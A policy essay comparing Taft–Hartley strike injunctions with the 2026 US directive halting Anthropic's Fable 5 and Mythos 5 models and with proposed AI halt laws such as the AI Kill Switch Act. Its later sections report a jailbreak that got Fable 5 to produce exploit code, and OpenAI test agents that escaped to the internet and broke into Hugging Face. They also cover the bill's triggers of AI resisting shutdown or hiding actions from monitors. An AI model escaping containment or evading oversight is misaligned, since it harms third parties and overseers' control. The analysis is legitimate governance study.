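A request to halt an AI model would probably resemble the steel case more than the Chicago one. The government might file a senior security official's sworn statement, backed by classified test results, that the model can help attackers break into power stations. The company's engineers might know the model far better than the official. But Nathan's affidavit did little to help the steelworkers, and a judge who followed Frankfurter and Harlan would be reluctant to side with the company's experts on national security.

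Secrecy would make this worse. Marovitz could examine the government's claim because the union saw the affidavits, objected to them and called its own witnesses. A company whose lawyers could not read the evidence would struggle to challenge it, so the judge would hear only one side on the most important point.

Technical evidence is difficult even when it is public. Marovitz wrote that the 200 strikers were 0.0009 percent of the country's 208,000 maritime workers, but the correct figure was about 0.1 percent. The mistake did not affect the result. Most people have some sense of how many dockworkers there are, but few judges would know how to interpret a model's score on a hacking test. A court-appointed expert with a security clearance could help judges with both secret and technical evidence.

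Like the steelworkers who proposed a partial reopening, an AI company might offer to block one dangerous capability, or cut off one group of customers, and keep the rest of the service running. Under a statute worded like Taft–Hartley, a judge following the steel ruling could treat that offer as irrelevant. Congress could avoid this by writing Douglas's demand into the law, so that the government would have to identify the dangerous capability and explain why a narrower order would not be enough. The hearing would take longer, but the judge could keep a temporary restraining order in force while witnesses testified, as Marovitz did in Chicago.

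## Were the emergencies real, and did the 80 days settle the disputes?

Judges took most of the government's forecasts of harm on trust. Two later studies for the Labor Department concluded that people usually overestimated the damage from big strikes, though neither study rules out a real danger in a particular case. The emergency injunction had mixed results in settling disputes. Courts issued 25 through 1968. In 13 of those disputes, the two sides reached agreement while the injunction was in force, and in seven, employees struck after it ended.

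### Did the strikes do as much damage as the courts expected?

E. Robert Livernash, a professor of business administration at Harvard, led a study of the 1950s steel strikes that the Labor Department published in January 1961. His team modelled how the steel industry would have behaved without strikes and concluded that people "usually seriously exaggerated" the strikes' economic impact. LeRoy and Johnson describe the study as an independent inquiry and compare its findings with those of the court that stopped the 1959 strike.

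The team thought it was a mistake to assume that the mills would otherwise have run at full output, since American industry generally ran well below capacity. Customers who saw a strike coming stocked up, so the mills made more steel before the strike and again afterwards, when customers refilled their stocks. Anyone who counted only the weeks of the strike missed both increases. A long steel strike also tended to limit itself, because once many industries ran short of steel, they pressed both sides to settle.

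The trial judge in 1959 had made a much gloomier forecast. He found that if the strike continued, it would put about 1.8 million people out of work by the end of November and about 3 million by the end of December. LeRoy and Johnson treat the study as contradicting these findings, but the judge's injunction stopped the strike, so nobody could check his prediction.

The court's figures for steel stocks give a rough idea of how long the cushion would have lasted. Stocks had fallen from 24.8 million tons to 10 million in about 14 weeks:

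(24.8 − 10) million tons ÷ 14 weeks ≈ 1.06 million tons a week.

At that rate the last 10 million tons would have run out in a little over nine weeks, around Christmas, and some kinds of steel much sooner. *Time* put the remaining stocks lower, at 7 million tons, and reported that the Commerce Department had told steelmakers to give top priority to missiles, launching sites and nuclear submarines. A speech in the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Collective Bargaining and the Public Interest* later blamed the 116-day strike for "grave economic dislocations" that showed up in the 1960 recession. The strike probably did the economy little harm in its early weeks, but by October the danger was more serious than the study's general conclusion suggests.

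On defence, however, the study weakened the government's case. It cited a Commerce Department analysis which found that part of the industry could meet defence needs and that a partial reopening was technically and economically feasible. This contradicted what the president's chief economic adviser had sworn in 1959. Livernash's team also saw no reason an injunction could not apply to a single plant or group of plants.

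The Labor Department's second study, published in January 1970, examined foreign trade during and after three periods of dock strikes. It found that the strikes had no visible effect on industrial production, retail sales, national income or total employment. They did not seem to cause shortages either, with a few exceptions such as sugar cane and parts for some foreign vehicles. As in steel, this was because traders moved goods early when they expected a strike, and the ports made up much of the lost trade afterwards.

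Courts had expected far worse from strikes on the same docks. In 1953 a New York judge predicted a serious fuel shortage as winter approached, and in 1964 another warned that New York City depended on ships for much of its food. In 1968 a court said a strike would affect the jobs of well over a million people. The fuel prediction looks wrong, because the 1970 study found that a longshore strike does not affect petroleum imports.

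But the injunctions may have helped to produce the study's reassuring results. An importer who knows that a court has forbidden a strike until 20 December has up to 80 days to stockpile goods. Some of the stockpiling that limited the harm from these strikes may have happened because the government had delayed them, and a strike without such notice could have done more harm.

Academic work supported the government studies. In a 1981 paper cited by LeRoy and Johnson, the economists George Neumann and Melvin Reder examined strikes in 63 manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1977. They found no effect on output in 38 industries, small losses in 19 and higher output in six. The argument that strikes do little harm is weaker where one firm has a monopoly or where nobody can store the product. Users of a hosted AI model cannot stockpile its answers, so a halt order would start to hurt them on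 the first day.

Ports may also have become less able to catch up. *The National Impact of a West Coast Port Stoppage* estimates that the ten-day lockout in 2002 cost several billion dollars and reports that recovery took months. Two trade groups, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation, commissioned the analysis just before the next West Coast contract expired, when they had a strong incentive to stress the cost. Even so, a months-long recovery from a ten-day stoppage does not fit the view that ports catch up quickly.

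This evidence all concerns the economy, whereas the Supreme Court upheld the steel injunction on grounds of national safety. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nine of the first 29 disputes were in aerospace or atomic energy, and ten of the strikes involved fewer than 10,000 workers. A strike at the only factory that makes a helicopter engine could matter a great deal to the army without showing up in national income. The studies are therefore good evidence against the claim that these strikes endangered the country's "economic health," but much weaker evidence about their effect on the supply of weapons.

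### How the disputes ended

The Bureau's chronology gives the clearest account of outcomes. This table regroups its figures for the 29 disputes in which a president appointed a board of inquiry between 1947 and 1968.

| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Parties settled while the injunction was in force | 13 |
| Parties settled after the injunction ended, without a new strike | 3 |
| Parties settled after the injunction ended and employees struck | 7 |
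| Court enjoined a threatened strike, and no strike ever took place | 2 |
| Government did not seek an injunction | 4 |

Seven disputes led to a strike after the injunction. In five of them, the employees were resuming an earlier strike. In the other two, both in 1948, the injunction had only postponed the first walkout. Six of the seven disputes were between the International Longshoremen's Association and shipping companies on the Atlantic and Gulf docks. Courts issued seven injunctions in that industry, and strikes followed six of them, compared with only one of the 18 injunctions in all other industries. An average for the whole Act therefore obscures the difference between one bargaining relationship in which the procedure hardly ever worked and many in which a strike rarely followed.

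One of the four disputes without an injunction was a 1948 meatpacking strike by 83,000 workers. President Truman appointed a board and received its report, then let the strike continue even though it was long. The other three disputes involved no strike.

Later counts differ because they cover different years and divide the disputes differently. LeRoy and Johnson, building on a 1978 Labor Department report, list 32 disputes through 1978 and count 27 enjoined strikes. Adding the 2002 lockout brings the totals to 33 disputes and 28 enjoined stoppages. The Congressional Research Service counts 37 interventions, four more than the 33 disputes, citing an older analysis of its own. The gap probably comes from dock and shipping disputes, where a stoppage involving several unions or coasts could be counted as one dispute or several. For example, a single presidential order in October 1971 appears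 as two disputes in LeRoy and Johnson's table. The Congressional Research Service left the 1948 maritime strike and the 1959 steel strike off its own chart of outcomes because the unions involved had settled at different stages.

LeRoy and Johnson also count seven strikes that continued after an injunction, the same number the Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted by 1968. That looks too low, because West Coast dockworkers resumed their strike when a 1971 injunction ran out and stayed out until February 1972.

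### Why employees never accepted the last offer

The last-offer vote has the worst record of any step in the procedure. The National Labor Relations Board held 15 of these ballots through 1968, and employees rejected the offer in all 12 that produced an official result. In the other three, the unions did not finish voting, a settlement came before the agency certified the result, or the agency never announced a result. At the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory in 1948, employees rejected the offer 771 to 26.

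The ballot was based on the idea that union leaders might be blocking a deal their members would accept. House Democrats objected to that assumption in 1947, and the ballot results support them. By 1951, a Harvard Law Review comment quoted by LeRoy and Johnson had concluded that the ballot "appears to serve no useful purpose." In the 1953–54 dock dispute, the board of inquiry recommended against holding one.

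Employees risked little by rejecting an offer, because the talks continued and the employer learned that the offer was too low. An employer who expected a rejection had reason to hold back concessions for the days after the vote, as Avco seems to have done in 1967. Pacific Coast shipyard electricians did approve an offer that year, but their leaders had already agreed to it and the injunction had ended.

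### Does a pause help people to settle?

Livernash's team doubted that the 80 days settled disputes. An injunction removes the threat of a stoppage, and that threat makes both sides compromise. The team wrote that talks during most of an injunction period were "usually fruitless," and that negotiators repeated their disagreements until a stoppage was near again, when they began to bargain seriously.

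Expecting the government to step in can do harm even earlier. The 1951 Harvard comment observed that when a president appointed a board before the strike date, the parties often stopped negotiating until the court issued its order. It argued that mediators would do better if neither side knew in advance whether the government would allow a strike. Livernash's team thought that parties offered another way to settle would nearly always take it instead of settling by themselves. The docks fit this description. Over two decades, dock employers and unions negotiated nine contracts and two wage increases, and presidents used the emergency procedure seven times.

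The team was also sceptical about cooling off, since employees who have to wait for what they want may well get angrier. Congress had counted on publicity to produce settlements, but in steel it seems to have made compromise harder. Both sides hired public relations firms before the 1959 talks and cast each other "constantly in the role of the devil," which made it hard for either to be conciliatory in public.

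In *Major labor disputes*, David Cole, a former director of the federal mediation service, opposed the whole statutory approach. He wanted the president to announce that the government's job was to help through mediation, and to interfere only in the rare case of a genuine threat to national health or safety.

LeRoy and Johnson add that delay favours employers, who, according to a 1980 study, win more long strikes than unions do. They also offer evidence, which they call only suggestive, that injunctions discouraged later strikes. They say steel had about 100 strikes a year before the 1959 injunction and about half as many after it. Their own data make this effect doubtful, because the yearly average had already dropped to 72 in 1957–59, before the injunction could have had any effect, and was 70 in 1965–69.

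The injunctions did usually keep people at work, however. The Bureau counted 17 of the 25 enjoined disputes in which employees obeyed the order and did not strike afterwards. The Avco talks in 1967 and the West Coast port talks in 2002 both ended in contracts before the 80 days were up. Avco also fits the critics' description, because the deal came only near the deadline, and the deadline probably did more to produce it than the calm of the first two months. But the plant kept running in the meantime, as the president had wanted.

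Nobody can tell from these numbers how many disputes would have settled without an injunction, because nearly every strike ends eventually and there is no comparison group of similar disputes that presidents left alone. Presidents also chose which disputes to enjoin. The record understates how well the injunction worked if they chose the most stubborn disputes, and overstates it if they tended to act when public pressure was at its height and the parties were close to a deal.

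Two large strikes without an injunction show how much disputes vary. In 1965, a year in which the president never used the Act, three maritime unions stopped nearly 200 ships for 78 days. Time put the cost to the industry and its workers at $150 million and expected that at least 10 percent of the cargo diverted to foreign ships would never come back. The Labor Department's studies rarely found permanent losses of that kind. The 1997 strike at United Parcel Service ended after 15 days.

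When the injunction failed, presidents sometimes got a settlement another way. In the 1962–63 dock dispute, Time reported, neither the injunction nor the many federal mediators did any good. President Kennedy then named a three-man board under Senator Wayne Morse and threatened the two sides with action by Congress if they refused the board's final terms. A Taft–Hartley board can neither propose terms nor back them with such a threat.

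### The miners who stayed out

Only one of the 25 injunctions failed to stop or prevent a strike while it was in force. In February 1950, President Truman created a board of inquiry for a coal strike, and a federal court ordered the miners back to work. Their union formally told them to return, but they stayed out. The government prosecuted the union for contempt and lost, because it could not prove that the leaders were responsible for the disobedience. A few days later the union and the mine owners agreed on a contract. The official figures therefore include this dispute among the 13 settled during an injunction, although the miners were on strike the whole time.

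Coal miners had been slow to obey once before. In a 1948 dispute over pensions, they went back to work three weeks after the court issued a temporary restraining order. That time a judge fined both the union and its president for contempt.

The two cases show that a court can fine an organisation that has money and leaders, provided it can connect the leaders to the disobedience. It can do very little about hundreds of thousands of people who each decide to stay at home, because it cannot jail them all and jailing them would not restart coal production. A court could therefore act easily against an AI company that hosts its own model but, as with the miners, it could do less about people who had already downloaded a model's weights.

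### The disputes that presidents left alone

No president has appointed a board of inquiry since 2002. The next serious test came on the same West Coast docks, after the contract expired in 2014 and work slowed down. The Obama administration discussed appointing a board, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Labor Secretary joined the talks and the two sides reached an agreement without one. Some members of Congress responded with a bill that would have let a state governor appoint a board if the president did not.

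President Clinton had already declined twice to seek an injunction. During the 1997 United Parcel Service strike, three Republican governors pressed him to act, and one noted that the company had more than 23,500 employees in Illinois alone. LeRoy and Johnson think Clinton declined because of public opinion, since a Gallup poll found that 55 percent of people supported the strikers and 27 percent supported the company. Their evidence is circumstantial, but the Act didn't prevent a president from deciding on that basis. A year later, strikes at two parts plants shut down about 90 percent of General Motors' production and idled some 70,000 workers. This was very nearly the car strike that Kennedy had wanted the law to leave alone. Clinton encouraged the parties "to work it out."

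In 2023 United Parcel Service and the Teamsters union came close to another strike. The company was handling about a quarter of the packages shipped in the country each day, and talks had stalled. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 July, six days before the old contract expired, so President Biden never had to decide whether a strike would be an emergency.

The case for using the Act was stronger in October 2024, when the International Longshoremen's Association closed the East and Gulf coast ports in its first strike in 47 years. The union's president, Harold Daggett, said on the first day that "this world will collapse" if the strike lasted a month or two. The Center for Maritime Strategy allowed for exaggeration but still thought a strike of a month or more would devastate the economy. Biden did not seek an injunction. Within days the union suspended the strike after reaching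 a tentative wage agreement, and extended the talks to 15 January 2025.

Six of seven injunctions in this industry had ended in another strike, but this time a partial deal on wages reopened the ports without an injunction. One dispute is not enough to show that the Act was unnecessary, because the possibility of an injunction may have influenced the bargaining. No president appears to have used the procedure, or publicly threatened to, in 2025 or 2026, so the 2002 injunction is still the most recent.

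## How did the US government halt an AI model in June 2026, and under what power?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later. No judge approved the order beforehand, and lawyers disagree about whether export law allows it.

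### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

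The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent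 every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would essentially stop new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

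In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with testing, computing power for research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It presented these promises as an extension of existing work. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described similar promises as conditions of Fable 5's return.

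### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary of it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks called the export control a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."

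Anthropic's description of its models gives this account some support. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, which was open to the public, had the same abilities but restricted them with safeguards. An official who learned that one safeguard had failed could not immediately tell whether the others would work.

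Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. In later tests, Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

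Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that wanted the halt lifted. But the government does not appear to have published anything that contradicts it, and the jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence. That makes a halt of a few days easier to defend than one of 18 days.

The jailbreak also does not explain the whole order. It concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a rival claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. This would explain why the order included Mythos 5 and focused on foreigners, but the article reports it only as something some people believe.

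Others suspected the June order was revenge. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says he did this after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred using the models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the government really thought the order's restrictions were necessary, it should have applied them to other labs' models too.

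Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label, a separate dispute. In August, a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, and the company asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Neither ruling establishes why Commerce acted in June. The feud did give people a reason to distrust the official explanation, and the government published no evidence that might have reassured them.

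### A licence requirement sent by letter

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the regulations. The bureau usually publishes rules that apply to everybody, but it can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

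The government never published the Anthropic letter, but Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

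Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knew of no precedent for using these provisions, which concern Russian and Chinese intelligence services, against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything, since a person abroad who uses a hosted model receives only text. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives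 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

The government has two possible answers. The first relies on distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities this way, access to the model might amount to a release of its technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the regulations still do not count giving a foreigner the program as a release.

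Rozenshtein suggested the second answer, that the export is the model's dangerous output, which the user certainly receives. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But on this theory, the government can justify banning all foreign use only if the model's filters can't reliably stop such output, so the legal case depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs.

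Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The American company, which had employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. Its complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed, which removed most of the practical reason for the case.

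As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the directive was lawful, and no second directive seems to have taken a public model offline. The bureau returned to remote access on 16 November with an interim rule on advanced chips and some foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as covering remote access to computing power. The rule does not settle the June dispute, because using someone else's computers to train a model is different from asking a finished model a question.

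### The executive order and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks had phoned the president that morning with a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could become licensing.

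The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models before release, so officials can look for security risks. The May draft allowed 90 days for this. The signed version allows up to 30, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Section 3(c) of both versions contains the same disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Perez adds that the order doesn't specify who may halt a model and gave the June directive no legal basis.

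R Street, a free-market think tank, called the directive the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. This fairly describes how the policy changed within ten days, but the directive and the order are legally compatible. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises and does not remove any power the Commerce Department already had under the 2018 Act.

The government sent OpenAI a request rather than an order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but after the request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news." According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" but saw it as the best route to wider access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech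 allies* (2026) reported that even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

No statute obliged OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024.

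### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The administration punished one company, and two weeks later the next one agreed to a request. Officials then completed the review framework in early August without publishing it. Conner imagines a president secretly approving one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the other's.

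Conner accepts in the same article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Conner asks Congress for a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

In October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a group that litigates against abuses of executive power, had sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its list of participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's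 secret rules for AI model release*).

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, made the argument before Conner. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary approval system. He said the Fable order and the GPT-5.6 request had proved it.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

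"Licensing" is an accurate word for what happened to Anthropic, since the letter imposed a licence requirement. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI, which already had a testing agreement and may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, according to an analysis in Just Security. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products on 90 minutes' notice, and this very likely affected its answer.

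Employers and unions have also bargained under the threat of government action, but they knew that under the Taft–Hartley Act the government would have to persuade a judge and that any order would expire. OpenAI had no assurance that a letter from the Commerce Department would be subject to either limit.

### What Truman's steel seizure implies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. President Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry under the Taft–Hartley Act and sought an emergency injunction. But the union had already delayed its strike for 99 days while a federal board studied the dispute, longer than an injunction would have lasted. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

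The owners sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It described one of the procedures as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black also noted that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of seizure when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act.

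Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

The June directive is harder to attack on these grounds because it relied on a power that Congress had supposedly delegated. If the 2018 Act covers access to a hosted model, Commerce was acting with Congress's approval, and *Youngstown* supports the government. Otherwise, the government would need some other authority, which under *Youngstown* is difficult to find in the presidency alone. A judge would therefore have to start with the meaning of "export" and "release," and might never reach the constitutional question.

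The House thought a new law was necessary to cover remote access, which could suggest that Congress withheld this power too. But the bill was still pending in June, and a pending bill is much weaker evidence than one Congress has rejected. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14,409 does not show that Congress withheld the power either, because it came from the president, and the *Youngstown* test depends on what Congress wanted.

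The ruling has even less bearing on GPT-5.6. The steel companies could challenge an order that took their mills, but a court has little to strike down when a company agrees to a request.

*Youngstown* could matter more if Congress passed an AI law modelled on Taft–Hartley. If that law required a public report and a judge's approval, a president who found this too slow and shut down a model on his own authority would be in much the same position as Truman. But if the new law left the export statute untouched, the president could send another letter and claim that Congress had authorised it. Conner's proposal addresses this by applying its safeguards to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used."

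### The directive beside the Taft–Hartley procedure

| Feature | Emergency injunction | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stoppage in all or a substantial part of an industry that will imperil national health or safety | Emerging technology essential to national security, and a risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Fact-finding | A board of inquiry reports on the dispute | Amazon's jailbreak report, with no review by other agencies |
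| Publicity | The president must publish the board's report | A confidential letter, which Bloomberg printed four days later |
| Judge | Must approve the order before it binds anyone | None beforehand; a customer sued after 11 days |
| Time limit | 80 days | No known end date; Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| Report to Congress | The president must report at the end | None known; an official answered questions at a July hearing |

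That official was Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. He told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A Taft–Hartley board has to report both sides' positions, even when it is rushed. Anthropic says it worked through the Amazon report with the government in the two weeks after the order, when its models were already offline.

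Neither trigger gives officials a way to measure danger. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first test if Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right. But the companies writing the scale would themselves face a halt, so a legislature would probably want somebody else to set the threshold. The scale also covers only misuse by people, so it would be little help with an agent that does damage on its own.

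The directive lasted a much shorter time than the Avco and West Coast port injunctions, but the unions and employers in those disputes knew when the order would end, and Anthropic did not. A company losing customers every day, with no end date, has good reason to accept whatever terms the government offers. Anthropic's promises about future models have outlasted the order, but a Taft–Hartley court cannot impose duties that last beyond its injunction.

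The Commerce Department's power was better suited to the problem in one respect, because the department could narrow its own order. Lutnick's second letter narrowed the June order after two weeks, so that organisations defending critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed offline. Under Taft–Hartley, the 1959 steel ruling let the government reopen a whole industry without showing that a partial reopening would fail. A court could also narrow an injunction, but nothing in Taft–Hartley would require the government to request that.

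## Which AI laws and bills let a government order a halt?

Congress has never passed a law for halting a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have such laws. A U.S. House bill from July 2026 would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, and a California report from November recommends giving the state a similar power.

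Under all of these powers, an official's order binds the company before any judge has reviewed it. Under Taft–Hartley, nobody has to obey until a judge issues the injunction. The injunction also ends after 80 days, whereas neither the House bill nor the foreign laws set an end date for a halt.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the more detailed of the two American proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The description below is based on a draft dated 13 July, which Lieu's office posted.

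The Secretary of Homeland Security gives the order through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but nobody has to publish a report first.

The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

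The bill sets a high threshold for actual harm but a very low one for suspicious behaviour. An agent that edits a log file to cover up a mistake has arguably concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the bill does not require the mistake to have hurt anyone. Kennedy's 1947 complaint about words that "could cover anything" applies fairly well to this part of the trigger.

The incident must also have happened already. A president can seek a Taft–Hartley injunction against a strike that is only threatened, but the Secretary could not order a halt just because tests suggested a model was about to cause a disaster. The June 2026 directive would probably not have met this requirement either. Amazon's researchers had persuaded a model to help them, but there was no known harm and no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

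The trigger also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is awkward because the best-known loss of control in 2026 began in a test. Perez recounts that some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

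OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The government could argue that the bill's testing exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment." The company could reply that it was doing "other structured testing," which the bill does not define. The bill was drafted before the disclosure, which may explain the gap, but a kill-switch law should settle whether the exclusion still applies after an escape.

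The bill covers large commercial systems. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Its operator must offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt every new model. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. But a court might read "such technology" as the company's models in general. The Secretary could also rewrite the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill tells the department to update every year.

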